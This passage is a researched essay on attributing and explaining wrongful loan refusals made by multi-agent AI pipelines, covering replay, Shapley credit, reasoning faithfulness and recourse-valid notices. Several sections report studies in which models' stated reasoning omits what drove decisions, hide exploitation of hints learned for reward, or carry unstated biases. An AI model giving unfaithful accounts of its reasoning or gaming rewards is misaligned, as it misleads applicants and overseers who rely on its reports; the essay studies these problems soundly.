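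*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) doesn't use the correct answer, so its position is closer to that of a lender that doesn't yet know whether a refusal was wrong. At each point where one agent uses another's output, a model judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. A final judgement based on the whole run may overrule these findings. In the loan case, the method would examine the point where the $2,800 reached the verification agent. That agent passed on somebody else's error and also broke its own instructions, and a simple list of who received what from whom would show neither.

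The method does best on errors researchers inserted on purpose. In one set of these, it found the right step in 80.9% of runs. Among natural failures, a decision it flagged for introducing an error was the decisive one only 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for unflagged decisions. An investigator can use these flags to decide where to look first, but a lender shouldn't treat one as a finding of fault.

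*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removed irrelevant parts of the trace before a model read it, and the model then identified the agent responsible for a failure 72.3% of the time and the step 50.0% of the time. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to keep searching very long logs raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed causes and false alarms, from 0.471 to 0.608. Half of those logs were longer than 286,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

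A lending pipeline with a few steps in a fixed order is more like the short runs than the long ones, but even on short runs the best methods are wrong almost half the time. Early mistakes, such as the document agent's misreading, may also be harder to find than late ones. In one of the three systems in TraceElephant, models found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, probably because an early error often has no visible effect until much later.

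Some of the scores may also not measure what they are meant to. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. In most of the failures they collected, an agent gave up early, and the convention is to label the point where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still beat the rule on other data. In the loan case, the rule would pick the final test, which was the only part of the pipeline that made no mistake.

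### Correct one action and run the pipeline again

Replay offers firmer evidence than a reader's opinion. Zhang and colleagues define the test formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent i at step t, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it and let everything after it adjust. The error is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

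Zhang and colleagues used this as a definition and left their experts to judge whether each error met it. Canale and Soulis carry out the test. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 runs in which the agent still failed when it tried again. A second model takes each failed run and selects one step and an action to replace it. The software restores the state before that step and applies the new action, and the original agent continues from there five times.

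The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so each correction needs a control. Canale and Soulis replay the original action from the same point, also five times, and subtract:

effect of the correction = success rate with the new action − success rate with the old action

The control matters because a replay can succeed even when nothing is changed. When a step was chosen at random and left unchanged, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of replays. *MASIF* (2026) reports that replay without any change rescued 42.1% of the failed runs of one system for solving mathematics problems. Correcting the errors found in those runs brought no clear further benefit, although corrections helped substantially in four of the seven setups tested. Without the control, an investigator who sees a refusal become an approval after a correction might mistake luck for the effect of the correction.

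Canale and Soulis tested 13 current models as investigators. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model. Each run involved a single agent, so the experiment doesn't test how well models can follow an error from one agent to another.

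Picking the same step as most other models was a different skill from repairing the run. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models picked, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth for repairs. Changing different steps can also repair the same run. In one failed refund task, seven models replaced the final email to the customer, and the agent then succeeded in all five replays. Claude Fable 5.1 went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order, and the agent succeeded in three of five replays. The first repair fixes a faulty output and the second supplies missing information, but both correctly identify something that would have changed the result.

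### What replay shows in the loan case

The investigator can begin with the two grounds for refusal, changing one intermediate output at a time, and then move back to the agents.

| Change | Debt ratio | Income verified? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No | Refuse |
| Set only the debt ratio to 35% | 35% | No | Refuse |
| Clear only the "could not be verified" flag | 50% | Yes | Refuse |
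| Make both changes | 35% | Yes | Approve |
| Correct the income reading to $4,000 | 35% | Yes | Approve |
| Make the verification agent order a second reading, which finds $4,000 | 35% | Yes | Approve |

The second and third rows show that the outcome was overdetermined, since either failed test was enough to produce it. The fifth row shows that both failures came from one figure. An investigator who stopped at the third row would miss this and might conclude that neither test mattered.

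The last row assumes that the second reading finds both pay slips, but an agent that missed one the first time may miss it again. If the second reading also gave $2,800, the lender would refuse the loan even though the verification agent behaved correctly. The investigator should therefore run the second reading several times on the original images and report how often it finds the missing slip.

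The fifth row needs a control. Suppose the investigator leaves the $2,800 figure in place and runs the verification agent 20 times. In five of those runs, the agent follows its instructions, and each time the second reading is right. The loan is therefore approved in 25% of replays without the investigator correcting the figure. If correcting it leads to approval every time, the correction adds 75 percentage points to the approval rate, not 100.

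That difference matters to whoever has to repair the pipeline, because it shows that the verification agent sometimes does its job. It matters less to the applicant, because the control measures only how the pipeline tends to behave. The trace records that on the day of the decision, the agent didn't order a second reading and the lender refused the loan on an income of $2,800.

Both ways of reversing the refusal have counterparts in Canale and Soulis's results. Replacements that redid a faulty operation raised the success rate by 46.5 points on average, and those that made the agent read something it had skipped raised it by 41.1 points. The two groups involved different tasks, so the small gap between them is little evidence that one kind of replacement works better than the other.

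### Two rules that blame different agents

Since correcting either agent reverses the refusal, replay alone can't show which one was responsible. Researchers need a single answer to score their methods against, so they add a rule for choosing one agent, though they don't all use the same rule.

Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error. That is the document agent's misreading, because it came first and correcting it leads to approval.

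Chen, Wang and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. After the document agent recorded $2,800, the pipeline could still have approved the loan, because the verification agent was supposed to catch such errors. Once that agent recorded "income could not be verified" and passed the application on, the final rule had to refuse it, so under this definition the verification agent is responsible. The researchers give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through.

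Shah's rule would probably also pick the verification agent. Shah has the model redo a step, without correcting it, and then lets the rest of the run follow. An early step can look important only because rerunning it also reruns every later step, so Shah chooses the latest step where rerunning still makes a detectable difference. Rerunning the verification agent sometimes leads to a second reading and an approval, but rerunning the final rule always leads to a refusal.

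Experts disagree in practice as well. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps before discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired specialists marked every faulty step in 289 runs without being told what to look for. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first.

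In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several valid attributions, and that language models did poorly on earlier tests partly because reasonable answers were marked wrong. That seems right for the loan case. "The document agent misread the income" and "the verification agent skipped a check" are both true, and a lender that recorded only one would have an incomplete file. Which fact to put first depends on the purpose. Someone correcting the applicant's data needs to know about the misreading, but the skipped check may be more useful for preventing the next wrongful refusal, because a working check would also catch misreadings of other documents.

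Specific written instructions leave less room for disagreement. The verification agent's instructions set a threshold of 20% and the figures differed by 30%, so it clearly should have ordered a second reading. If its instructions had only been to "check income carefully", an expert could reasonably argue that it had done so, and the case for blaming it would be much weaker.

### Dividing the outcome among the agents

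An investigator can score every agent for its part in the outcome instead of naming one as responsible. The simplest method, leave-one-out, is to remove an agent, run the pipeline again and record how much the result changes.

Leave-one-out fails when the outcome is overdetermined. If the investigator removes the verification agent in the loan case, its flag disappears, but the debt ratio is still 50% and the lender still refuses. Removing the agent therefore gives it a score of zero, although correcting it to follow its instructions would have led to approval. Removing the document agent is even less helpful, because the final rule then has no income figure and cannot produce a decision.

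Correcting one agent at a time has the opposite problem. Each correction reverses the refusal, so each agent appears fully responsible and the scores add up to 2 for a single refusal. Shah describes this double counting and uses Shapley values to avoid it. In the loan case, the two agents are the participants, and an agent "joins" when it switches from correct behaviour to what it actually did.

| Document agent | Verification agent | Decision |
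|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Approve |
| Misreads the income | Correct | Approve |
| Correct | Would skip a second reading | Approve |
| Misreads the income | Skips the second reading | Refuse |

In the third row, the recorded and stated incomes match, so there is no second reading to skip. A refusal happens only when both mistakes occur. Whichever agent joins last adds the whole effect, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. The earlier calculation for this case gave the recorded income the full share because it treated the verification agent as a fixed formula. The share falls to ½ once the investigator allows that the agent could have chosen differently.

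Language models make these values harder to calculate, because each combination of steps gives a probability of failure rather than a fixed result. Shah tested the method on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the software redraws it. If both are redrawn, the run fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Keeping one step's original result raises this to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Whichever step is kept first therefore adds 21 percentage points and the other adds 70, so each step's average is 45.5 points, or 0.455. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

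Shah knew the true answer in that test from having designed the run, but nobody has yet checked the method in the same way on a real pipeline. The number of runs also rises quickly with the number of agents, because the investigator has to run every combination many times. Shah limits the number of runs by sampling the orders in which steps can join, which makes the shares less precise.

### Scoring agents from a single trace

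*Semantic Cooperative Games*, the method by Jiang and colleagues, avoids the reruns by dividing credit from a single trace. The trace links each part of the answer to sets of agents, and a program deletes any set that contains a smaller one sufficient for that part. The agents in each remaining set share its credit equally, with an adjustment when sets overlap.

In one of the researchers' examples, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E uses B's original to write the answer. B and E can produce the answer without C, so they each receive half the credit and C receives none.

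On the 50 medical questions, the method ranked agents much as exact Shapley values did, but it needed only about 14 language model calls per question, compared with 96 for exact calculation and 55 for leave-one-out. The error in its shares of credit was 6.61 on the paper's scale, compared with 15.08 for leave-one-out and 12.90 for asking a model to divide the credit. It recovered the right logical structure for 150 of 175 scored items.

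Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on four more complex workflows, where there is no exact answer to compare with. They inserted false statements into each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. Errors in the output of agents with higher contribution scores generally caused larger falls. The average rank correlation between contribution score and fall was 0.868 for moderate and strong errors and 0.612 for weak ones. For the workflow that applied legal rules, which was the most similar to a lending decision, the correlation never exceeded 0.700.

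Some agents contributed little content but could still ruin the result. The verification agent, for example, writes only a short note, but that note determines whether anyone looks at the pay slips again.

In the loan case, the method would overlook that agent. One route to the refusal runs from the document agent's figure through the debt ratio to the final rule. Another runs from the same figure through the verification agent's note to the final rule. The second route needs every agent the first one needs, plus the verification agent, so the program would delete it as redundant. The document agent and the final rule would each get half the credit, and the verification agent would get none.

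| Method | Document agent | Verification agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | No decision possible | 0 |
| Correct the agent's action | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values over both corrections | ½ | ½ |
| Links within a single trace | ½ | 0 |

The arithmetic in all of these scores is correct. The last row misses the verification agent because the second reading never took place, so there was no statement to link.

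In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, different models produced different links but similar shares. A lender could use these shares to decide which steps to replay first, especially in a large pipeline. It would have trouble defending them as an explanation of why it refused one applicant, because the applicant's lawyer could get different links from another model.

### When the refusal was correct

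All the work on failure attribution starts from a run already known to have failed. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its formal definition of failure attribution, where the method returns an agent and a step if the run failed and the empty set otherwise.

A lender rarely starts with that knowledge. The misread pay slip caused no crash or error message, and the refusal looked like any other. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter language model to pick out customer-service runs that had quietly failed, and it labelled 99% of runs as failures. A detector that read the agent's internal activity did much better, but they recommend it only for deciding which runs a person should review first. On TraceElephant, accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the agent searching for it didn't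 know the correct answer. A lender may have to open the pay slips to find the correct answer, and doing so would reveal the misreading without any attribution method.

A lender also owes reasons for a correct refusal, such as one based on a true debt ratio of 50%. There is no error for failure attribution to find in that case, but the investigator can still use replay by changing facts about the applicant. If the applicant had the same debts of $1,400 but an income of about $3,256 instead of $2,800, the ratio would fall just below 43% and the rule would approve the loan. The test shows that the refusal depended on the applicant's income and on a limit that the lender chose.

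Even when an agent has made a real mistake, naming it doesn't give the applicant a reason. From "The document agent was responsible", the applicant can't learn which figure was wrong, what it should have been or how it led to a refusal. Regulation B requires the factors that the lender considered, and the agent is only part of the lender's equipment. Wang and colleagues likewise present their method as an aid to diagnosis and warn against using it to assign accountability automatically. The lender can use the agent's name to find the step where the mistake happened, but the applicant needs to know about the income of $2,800, the missing pay slip and the two tests that the application failed as a result.

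## Test what the agents say about their own reasoning

Agents write a lot of readable text as they work, so the easiest way to explain a refusal is to quote or summarise that text. In the invented loan case, the lender could copy the verification agent's note, "income could not be verified", into the notice. This would mislead the applicant because the agent had skipped the second reading, even though the final rule did act on the note.

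### Reasoning, messages and later accounts

How much a text can prove depends on when an agent wrote it and who read it. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can affect the action because a model's next words depend on the words it has already written. It gives a possible explanation for the action, but it can't rule out other influences.

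A message from one agent to another is stronger evidence in one respect, because the trace shows that the second agent received it and replay can show whether the decision depended on it. Even a false message can be a cause of the decision. But the message alone is weak evidence of whether its content is true or why the sender wrote it.

A later account comes from an agent that took no part in the decision, such as the writing agent that drafts the notice in the loan case. That agent works only from the records it receives, so its account may summarise them accurately but adds no evidence about the decision, even if it is worded confidently.

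The same words can be a message or a later account, depending on when the agent gives them. At Allianz, a human handler reads the audit agent's summary before deciding on the payment, so the summary is a message and may change the decision. If the insurer asked for the summary a week after the decision, it would be a later account.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for reasoning text to count as a faithful explanation. Changing a written step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the written steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the steps must meet the proper standards of reasoning. The last requirement is debatable because, as the paper partly concedes, a faithful account of an agent's bad reasoning would contain that bad reasoning.

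### What the MASCA experiments left out

MASCA, the layered credit-assessment system, is meant to explain its decisions, but nobody has tested its explanations. Jajoo and colleagues list explainability as one of their four design aims, and they expect the models' reasoning to make credit decisions more transparent. The agents produce plenty of text, including a profile of the applicant and separate assessments of credit history, income and debt.

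The experiments measured how often the system classified applicants correctly, compared it with versions that had fewer layers, and looked for bias by gender and ethnicity. None of them tested whether an explanation matched how the system reached its decision, or whether an applicant could use it. The researchers could have begun to check the explanations against the 14 files in which changing the applicant's gender changed the outcome. They could have rerun each unchanged file to rule out chance, then searched the agents' text for any mention of gender.

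In their theory of the system, Jajoo and colleagues treat messages as signals that change what the receiving agent believes about the applicant. In one of their examples, the agent that builds the applicant's profile signals steady employment for someone whose employment is unstable, and the agent that assesses income approves by mistake. The second agent's explanation could quote that signal word for word and still give a false picture of the applicant.

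Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. Like MASCA, 21.7% of them relied on the text as an account of how the model reached its answer, either in their methods or in their claims about safety.

### Influences that the reasoning omits

A common test is to add a hint to an exam question and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint made the difference in those cases, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

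Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across types of hint, the rate was highest (79.4%) when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and lowest (35.5%) when the model was told that it had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. The low figure is worrying for pipelines, where agents often see earlier conclusions about the same case.

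These rates depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and a second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, gave 82.6% for the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judging was broader and the model may have changed between the studies. A lender therefore can't look up a model's faithfulness rate and apply it to loan files.

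An agent's final answer leaves out more than its reasoning does. Young's keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer didn't in 55.4% of them, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. A keyword search is a loose test, since a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But a lender that stores only each agent's final output probably discards the more informative text, and a later explanation based on those outputs will have the same gaps.

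### Loan decisions that turn on something unstated

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from credit decisions, and Barez and colleagues cite research warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on more realistic tasks, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model suggested attributes that might sway a decision, and the researchers generated two versions of each application meant to differ only in the attribute being tested. They flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions by more than chance and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

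Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applications that mentioned a minority religion, a net difference of about 90 applications in 2,500. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. A notice based on the refusal would cite a correct ratio that the model had discussed, but omit what changed the decision.

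Some of the unstated factors were less obvious than religion. Both Gemma 3 models favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, but their reasoning rarely mentioned the tone. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds because their statistical tests are strict. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for that reason. The models date from 2025.

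Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan.

### Reasoning text inside a pipeline

Agents in a pipeline get much of their information from tools and documents, and their reasoning text seems to be least complete about information from those sources. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models questions along with material that revealed the user's preferences. The same words appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

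All 15 models recorded it less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Across all cases with a preference, the share in which models followed it without recording it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The questions were about topics such as politics and ethics, so the gap may differ in size for credit. But a pay slip is a raw document, and the document agent's figure may well reach the next agent as a tool result.

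Telling the agents to cite their sources doesn't reliably solve this. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four others. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from user messages rose.

Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts without Thinking*, examined reasoning text in a working pipeline at Intel, where agents plan, retrieve documents, answer questions and check the answers for safety. The questions were about the system itself and about taking toy vehicles apart, as a stand-in for factory work. The quality of the reasoning correlated only weakly with the quality of the answers, and the reasoning was often incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong. The study used small models from early 2025,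 and it tested faithfulness only indirectly, because an accurate record of poor reasoning would get a low score. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness more directly and found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. A lender therefore can't show that an agent's stated reasoning is reliable by showing that the decision was right.

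In one of the Intel examples, the pipeline's output stated that it could communicate only in English. In its reasoning text, it had inferred this from a context that listed only English, but it replied sensibly to a question in German. Manuvinakurike and colleagues count this as a case where reasoning text hinders explanation. The text helps an engineer find the faulty inference, but it would mislead a user who trusted it.

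### Agents that check a written account

A lender can also have one agent write the explanation and another check it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 cases from five datasets, one of them on German credit. Each case had a table of SHAP values, the feature attributions discussed earlier. A narrator agent described the four most important inputs in plain language. An evaluator agent extracted the rank, direction and value that the narrative gave for each input, and a simple program compared these with the table. The narrator then revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 3.

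Two features of the experiment make this result look better than it is. The starting narratives came from an older model, and He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. The same evaluator also guided the revisions and gave the final score.

"Faithful" here means that the narrative matches the table. He and Martens state that they assume the table is faithful to the model. Lenders can't rely on this assumption, because the table changes with the choice of reference case. The check also doesn't test whether the facts behind the table are correct. In the loan case, a perfectly faithful narrative would give a debt ratio of 50%, when the true figure is 35%.

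When He and Martens added an agent to make the text flow better, 25 to 28 of the 30 faulty narratives were still faulty at the end. That agent sometimes suggested reversing the direction of an effect to fit common sense. One of the starting narratives said that a student's lack of family support lowered the chance of passing an exam, although the model had treated it as raising the chance. An applicant needs to see the model's actual reasons, even when they seem odd, because they may expose a fault in the model. A lender should therefore run the comparison again after the last edit for style.

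*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that were supposed to report a source faithfully. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it most often departed from the source without any sign of this in its reasoning.

### An error that survives accurate reporting

Suppose the verification agent in the loan case had ordered a second reading, as instructed, but that reading had also missed the pay slip.

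| Step | Received | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Two pay slips | Monthly income is $2,800 |
| Second reading | The same two pay slips | Monthly income is $2,800 |
| Verification agent | Two readings of $2,800 and a stated income of $4,000 | The documents do not support the stated income |
| Final rule | A debt ratio of 50% and unverified income | Refuse |
| Writing agent | The refusal and both grounds for it | Debts are too high for the income, and the documents do not support the stated income |

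The notice is wrong about the applicant, who earns $4,000, even though every step from the verification agent onwards accurately reflects what it received. A reviewer who compared each text with the one before would find nothing wrong, and replay would confirm that the two grounds led to the refusal. The notice looks better supported than before because two readings agree, but the same model may have made the same mistake twice.

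Manuvinakurike and colleagues compare chains of agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it along. Here the figure never changed, so only a comparison with the pay slips would reveal the error.

Summaries can also drop a warning. If the document agent had written "$2,800, based on one legible pay slip" and the next agent had passed on only "$2,800", the figure would be accurate, but nobody further along would have a reason to look for the other slip.

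### The case for using the text

Reasoning text affects an agent's decision more on some tasks than on others. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research arguing that a model needs the text to reach its decision when a task is complex enough, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the text's effect on the decision to the task's difficulty. An agent that reconciles several pay slips with a tax return probably depends on its written steps more than one that compares a ratio with 43%.

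Investigators can use an agent's written reasoning to decide where to look, even if it is incomplete. If an agent cites an applicant's surname as grounds for suspicion, the lender has found something to test and possibly a breach of the law. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that the surname had no effect on the decision.

Tools that read a model's internal activity are not yet a good substitute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools they tried made the agent's predictions better than those based on the transcript alone.

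Barez and colleagues also recommend keeping the text for communication and monitoring, alongside separate checks. They distinguish three failures, and how useful the text remains depends on which one occurs.

| Failure | How to detect it | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that something else produced | Change the inputs | Nothing as an explanation, because it actively misleads |
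| The text contains an error that the model silently corrects | Read the steps for inconsistencies | The answer is right, but the route may be wrong |
| The text omits a shortcut | Examine the model's internal activity | Useful after validation, because it is incomplete rather than false |

For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 without comment. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern, but described the ordinary method of carrying digits. The failure in the first row is the most harmful to an applicant, and a lender can look for it without seeing inside the model.

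### A test sequence for stated reasons

An investigator can test a stated reason in three steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the reason with the trace and the original documents.
2. Change the stated factor and replay the decision.
3. Change a factor that the text doesn't mention and replay again.

The comparison shows whether the agent received the information it cites, whether the value is right, and whether any check it describes took place. The stated reason "Income could not be verified" fails this comparison because the trace contains no request for a second reading.

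Changing the stated factor tests whether the decision depended on it. *Position* (2026) describes a version that alters the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the decision stays the same, the stated reason may be false, or several factors may each have been enough to produce the decision, so the investigator should also change all the stated reasons at once. Editing the agent's reasoning instead of the facts needs an extra control. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to change a model's behaviour, so it compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text.

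Karvonen and colleagues automated such experiments and ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, a model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two misleading labels in the code cut this to 1 in 30. A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2. The researchers treat only the measured outcomes as evidence, because they expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, even though they are often compelling.

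Changing an unstated factor is the hardest step because the investigator has to guess what to change. Sensible candidates include names, religion, tone, the order of documents and the opinions of other agents. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose candidates, and note that their method can't find a bias that isn't proposed. When they planted 40 hidden biases in a model, the method found 34.

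In the invented example below, an agent recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's recent job change as the reason. The job change is in the file, so the reason passes the first step.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 replays |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 |
| Job change removed | 26 |
| Applicant's letter rewritten in formal English | 11 |

Removing the stated reason makes almost no difference, while changing the tone of the letter reverses most of the refusals. The version of the file in the last row still contains the job change, so the job change alone would not usually have been enough to cause a refusal.

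Most unstated influences will be much weaker than this. With 30 replays of each version and a refusal rate near one half, chance produces a gap of 13 points or more about a third of the time, so a 3.7-point effect like the one for religion would be too small to detect. To find it, a lender has to test thousands of pairs of applications and count how many decisions flip in each direction. Such a test can show that a model is biased, but not that the bias decided a particular application.

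In the example, the effect of tone is large enough to see in a single file. The lender can't truthfully give the job change as the reason for the refusal, and no proper lending policy would allow a refusal based on informal English.

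## Write the notice and check that acting on it would work

A reason can match the trace and pass a replay, and still lead the applicant to a second refusal. The public-housing explanation written by Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, named the family's assets but not its home, although either one alone barred the family from admission. It added that the assets ruled the family out "regardless of other qualifying factors", which was true but gave no hint of a second problem. The family could have changed both facts.

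### Recourse validity

Arunkumar V uses the term recourse validity for what this explanation lacks. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval while the person still asks for the same thing. Advice to apply for a different grant, for example, doesn't count. In symbols, let x be the application, D(x) the decision on it, C the facts that the explanation cites and G the facts that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is an application y such that

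D(y) = approve, and y differs from x only in facts that belong to C and not to G.

Whether this holds depends on how the reasons for the refusal overlap. Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that forces the refusal, whatever else the file contains. The explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every such set, because any set left intact still forces the refusal. One reason is enough only if it shares a changeable fact with each of the others. Assets and home ownership share no facts, so neither is enough on its own.

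In the invented loan case, the answer depends on how far back the lender goes.

| Facts the lender describes | Reasons for the refusal | Fact in both reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the two tests | The debt ratio; the unverified income | None |
| Figures behind the tests | Recorded income with debt payments; recorded income with stated income | Recorded income |

Naming one failed test therefore gives the applicant no recourse, but naming the recorded income does. (The second row assumes that the verification agent always treats a mismatch as unverified income, as it did here.)

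### How often language models get this wrong

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact decision for every possible application. Three covered US food assistance, student aid and public housing, and four controlled access to software systems. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of the refusals that had several correct reasons would have stood if the applicant had acted on only one. In the seventh, an example policy for sharing code, the reasons all involved the user's role, so acting on any one of them was enough to reverse the refusal.

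Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't reveal the problem. Arunkumar V scored several checks by how well they separated recourse-valid explanations (those that would work if acted on) from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether a small model had cited that reason scored 0.93. When refusals had several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models.

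Language models acting as judges had the same problem. Three of them gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, but those ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at identifying the useful explanations. Arunkumar V also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation gave as reasons. On that question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A lender that wants a model to review its notices should first test the model on refusals where the lender can calculate the right answer.

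The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid when several reasons applied.

| Models | Asked why the request failed | Asked to name every rule that caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 frontier models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

Asking for every rule took one extra sentence in the prompt. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what to change instead changed the results by between −6 and +2 percentage points on the three models that Arunkumar V tried. More reasons made the task harder for every group. With four or more, the frontier models averaged 84% and the small ones 12%. When Gemma-4-31B couldn't see the rules, its share fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% for public housing. A writing agent that receives a decision without the rule behind it has the same disadvantage.

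These percentages make the explanations look more useful than they are, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't mention. Arunkumar V therefore also applied the changes that some explanations proposed. When three of the small models had to advise the person, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice as written worked in only 17% to 21%.

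The study has limits beyond its simplified rules and artificial cases. A language model identified the facts each explanation cited, although Arunkumar V checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on 95% of them. No applicants read the explanations.

The practical conclusion still seems sound. An organisation that owns the decision rule can compute every reason and use the language model only for the wording. Three small models given the full list of reasons wrote recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time on average.

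### Scores that no single change would fix

Refusals by a scoring model have a similar problem. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public credit datasets and listed, for each refused person, the four inputs with the largest SHAP or LIME values. For a simple model trained on home-equity applications, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists contained no input that the person could change on its own to get approval. A better ranking would solve only part of this, because only 41% of the people refused could get approval by changing one input. Another 37% would have to change at least two together, and for the remaining 22% no change would work.

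Cheon and colleagues rank inputs by a responsiveness score instead:

μⱼ = share of the feasible changes to input j alone that lead to approval

A score of 0 means that no change to that input alone would help, and 1 means that any feasible change would. These scores work well for advice but can't replace the legally required notice. If no change would help someone, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list and alerting developers or regulators, but a US lender must give the principal reasons for every refusal. A lender could give the required reasons first, then list the changes that would work under a separate heading.

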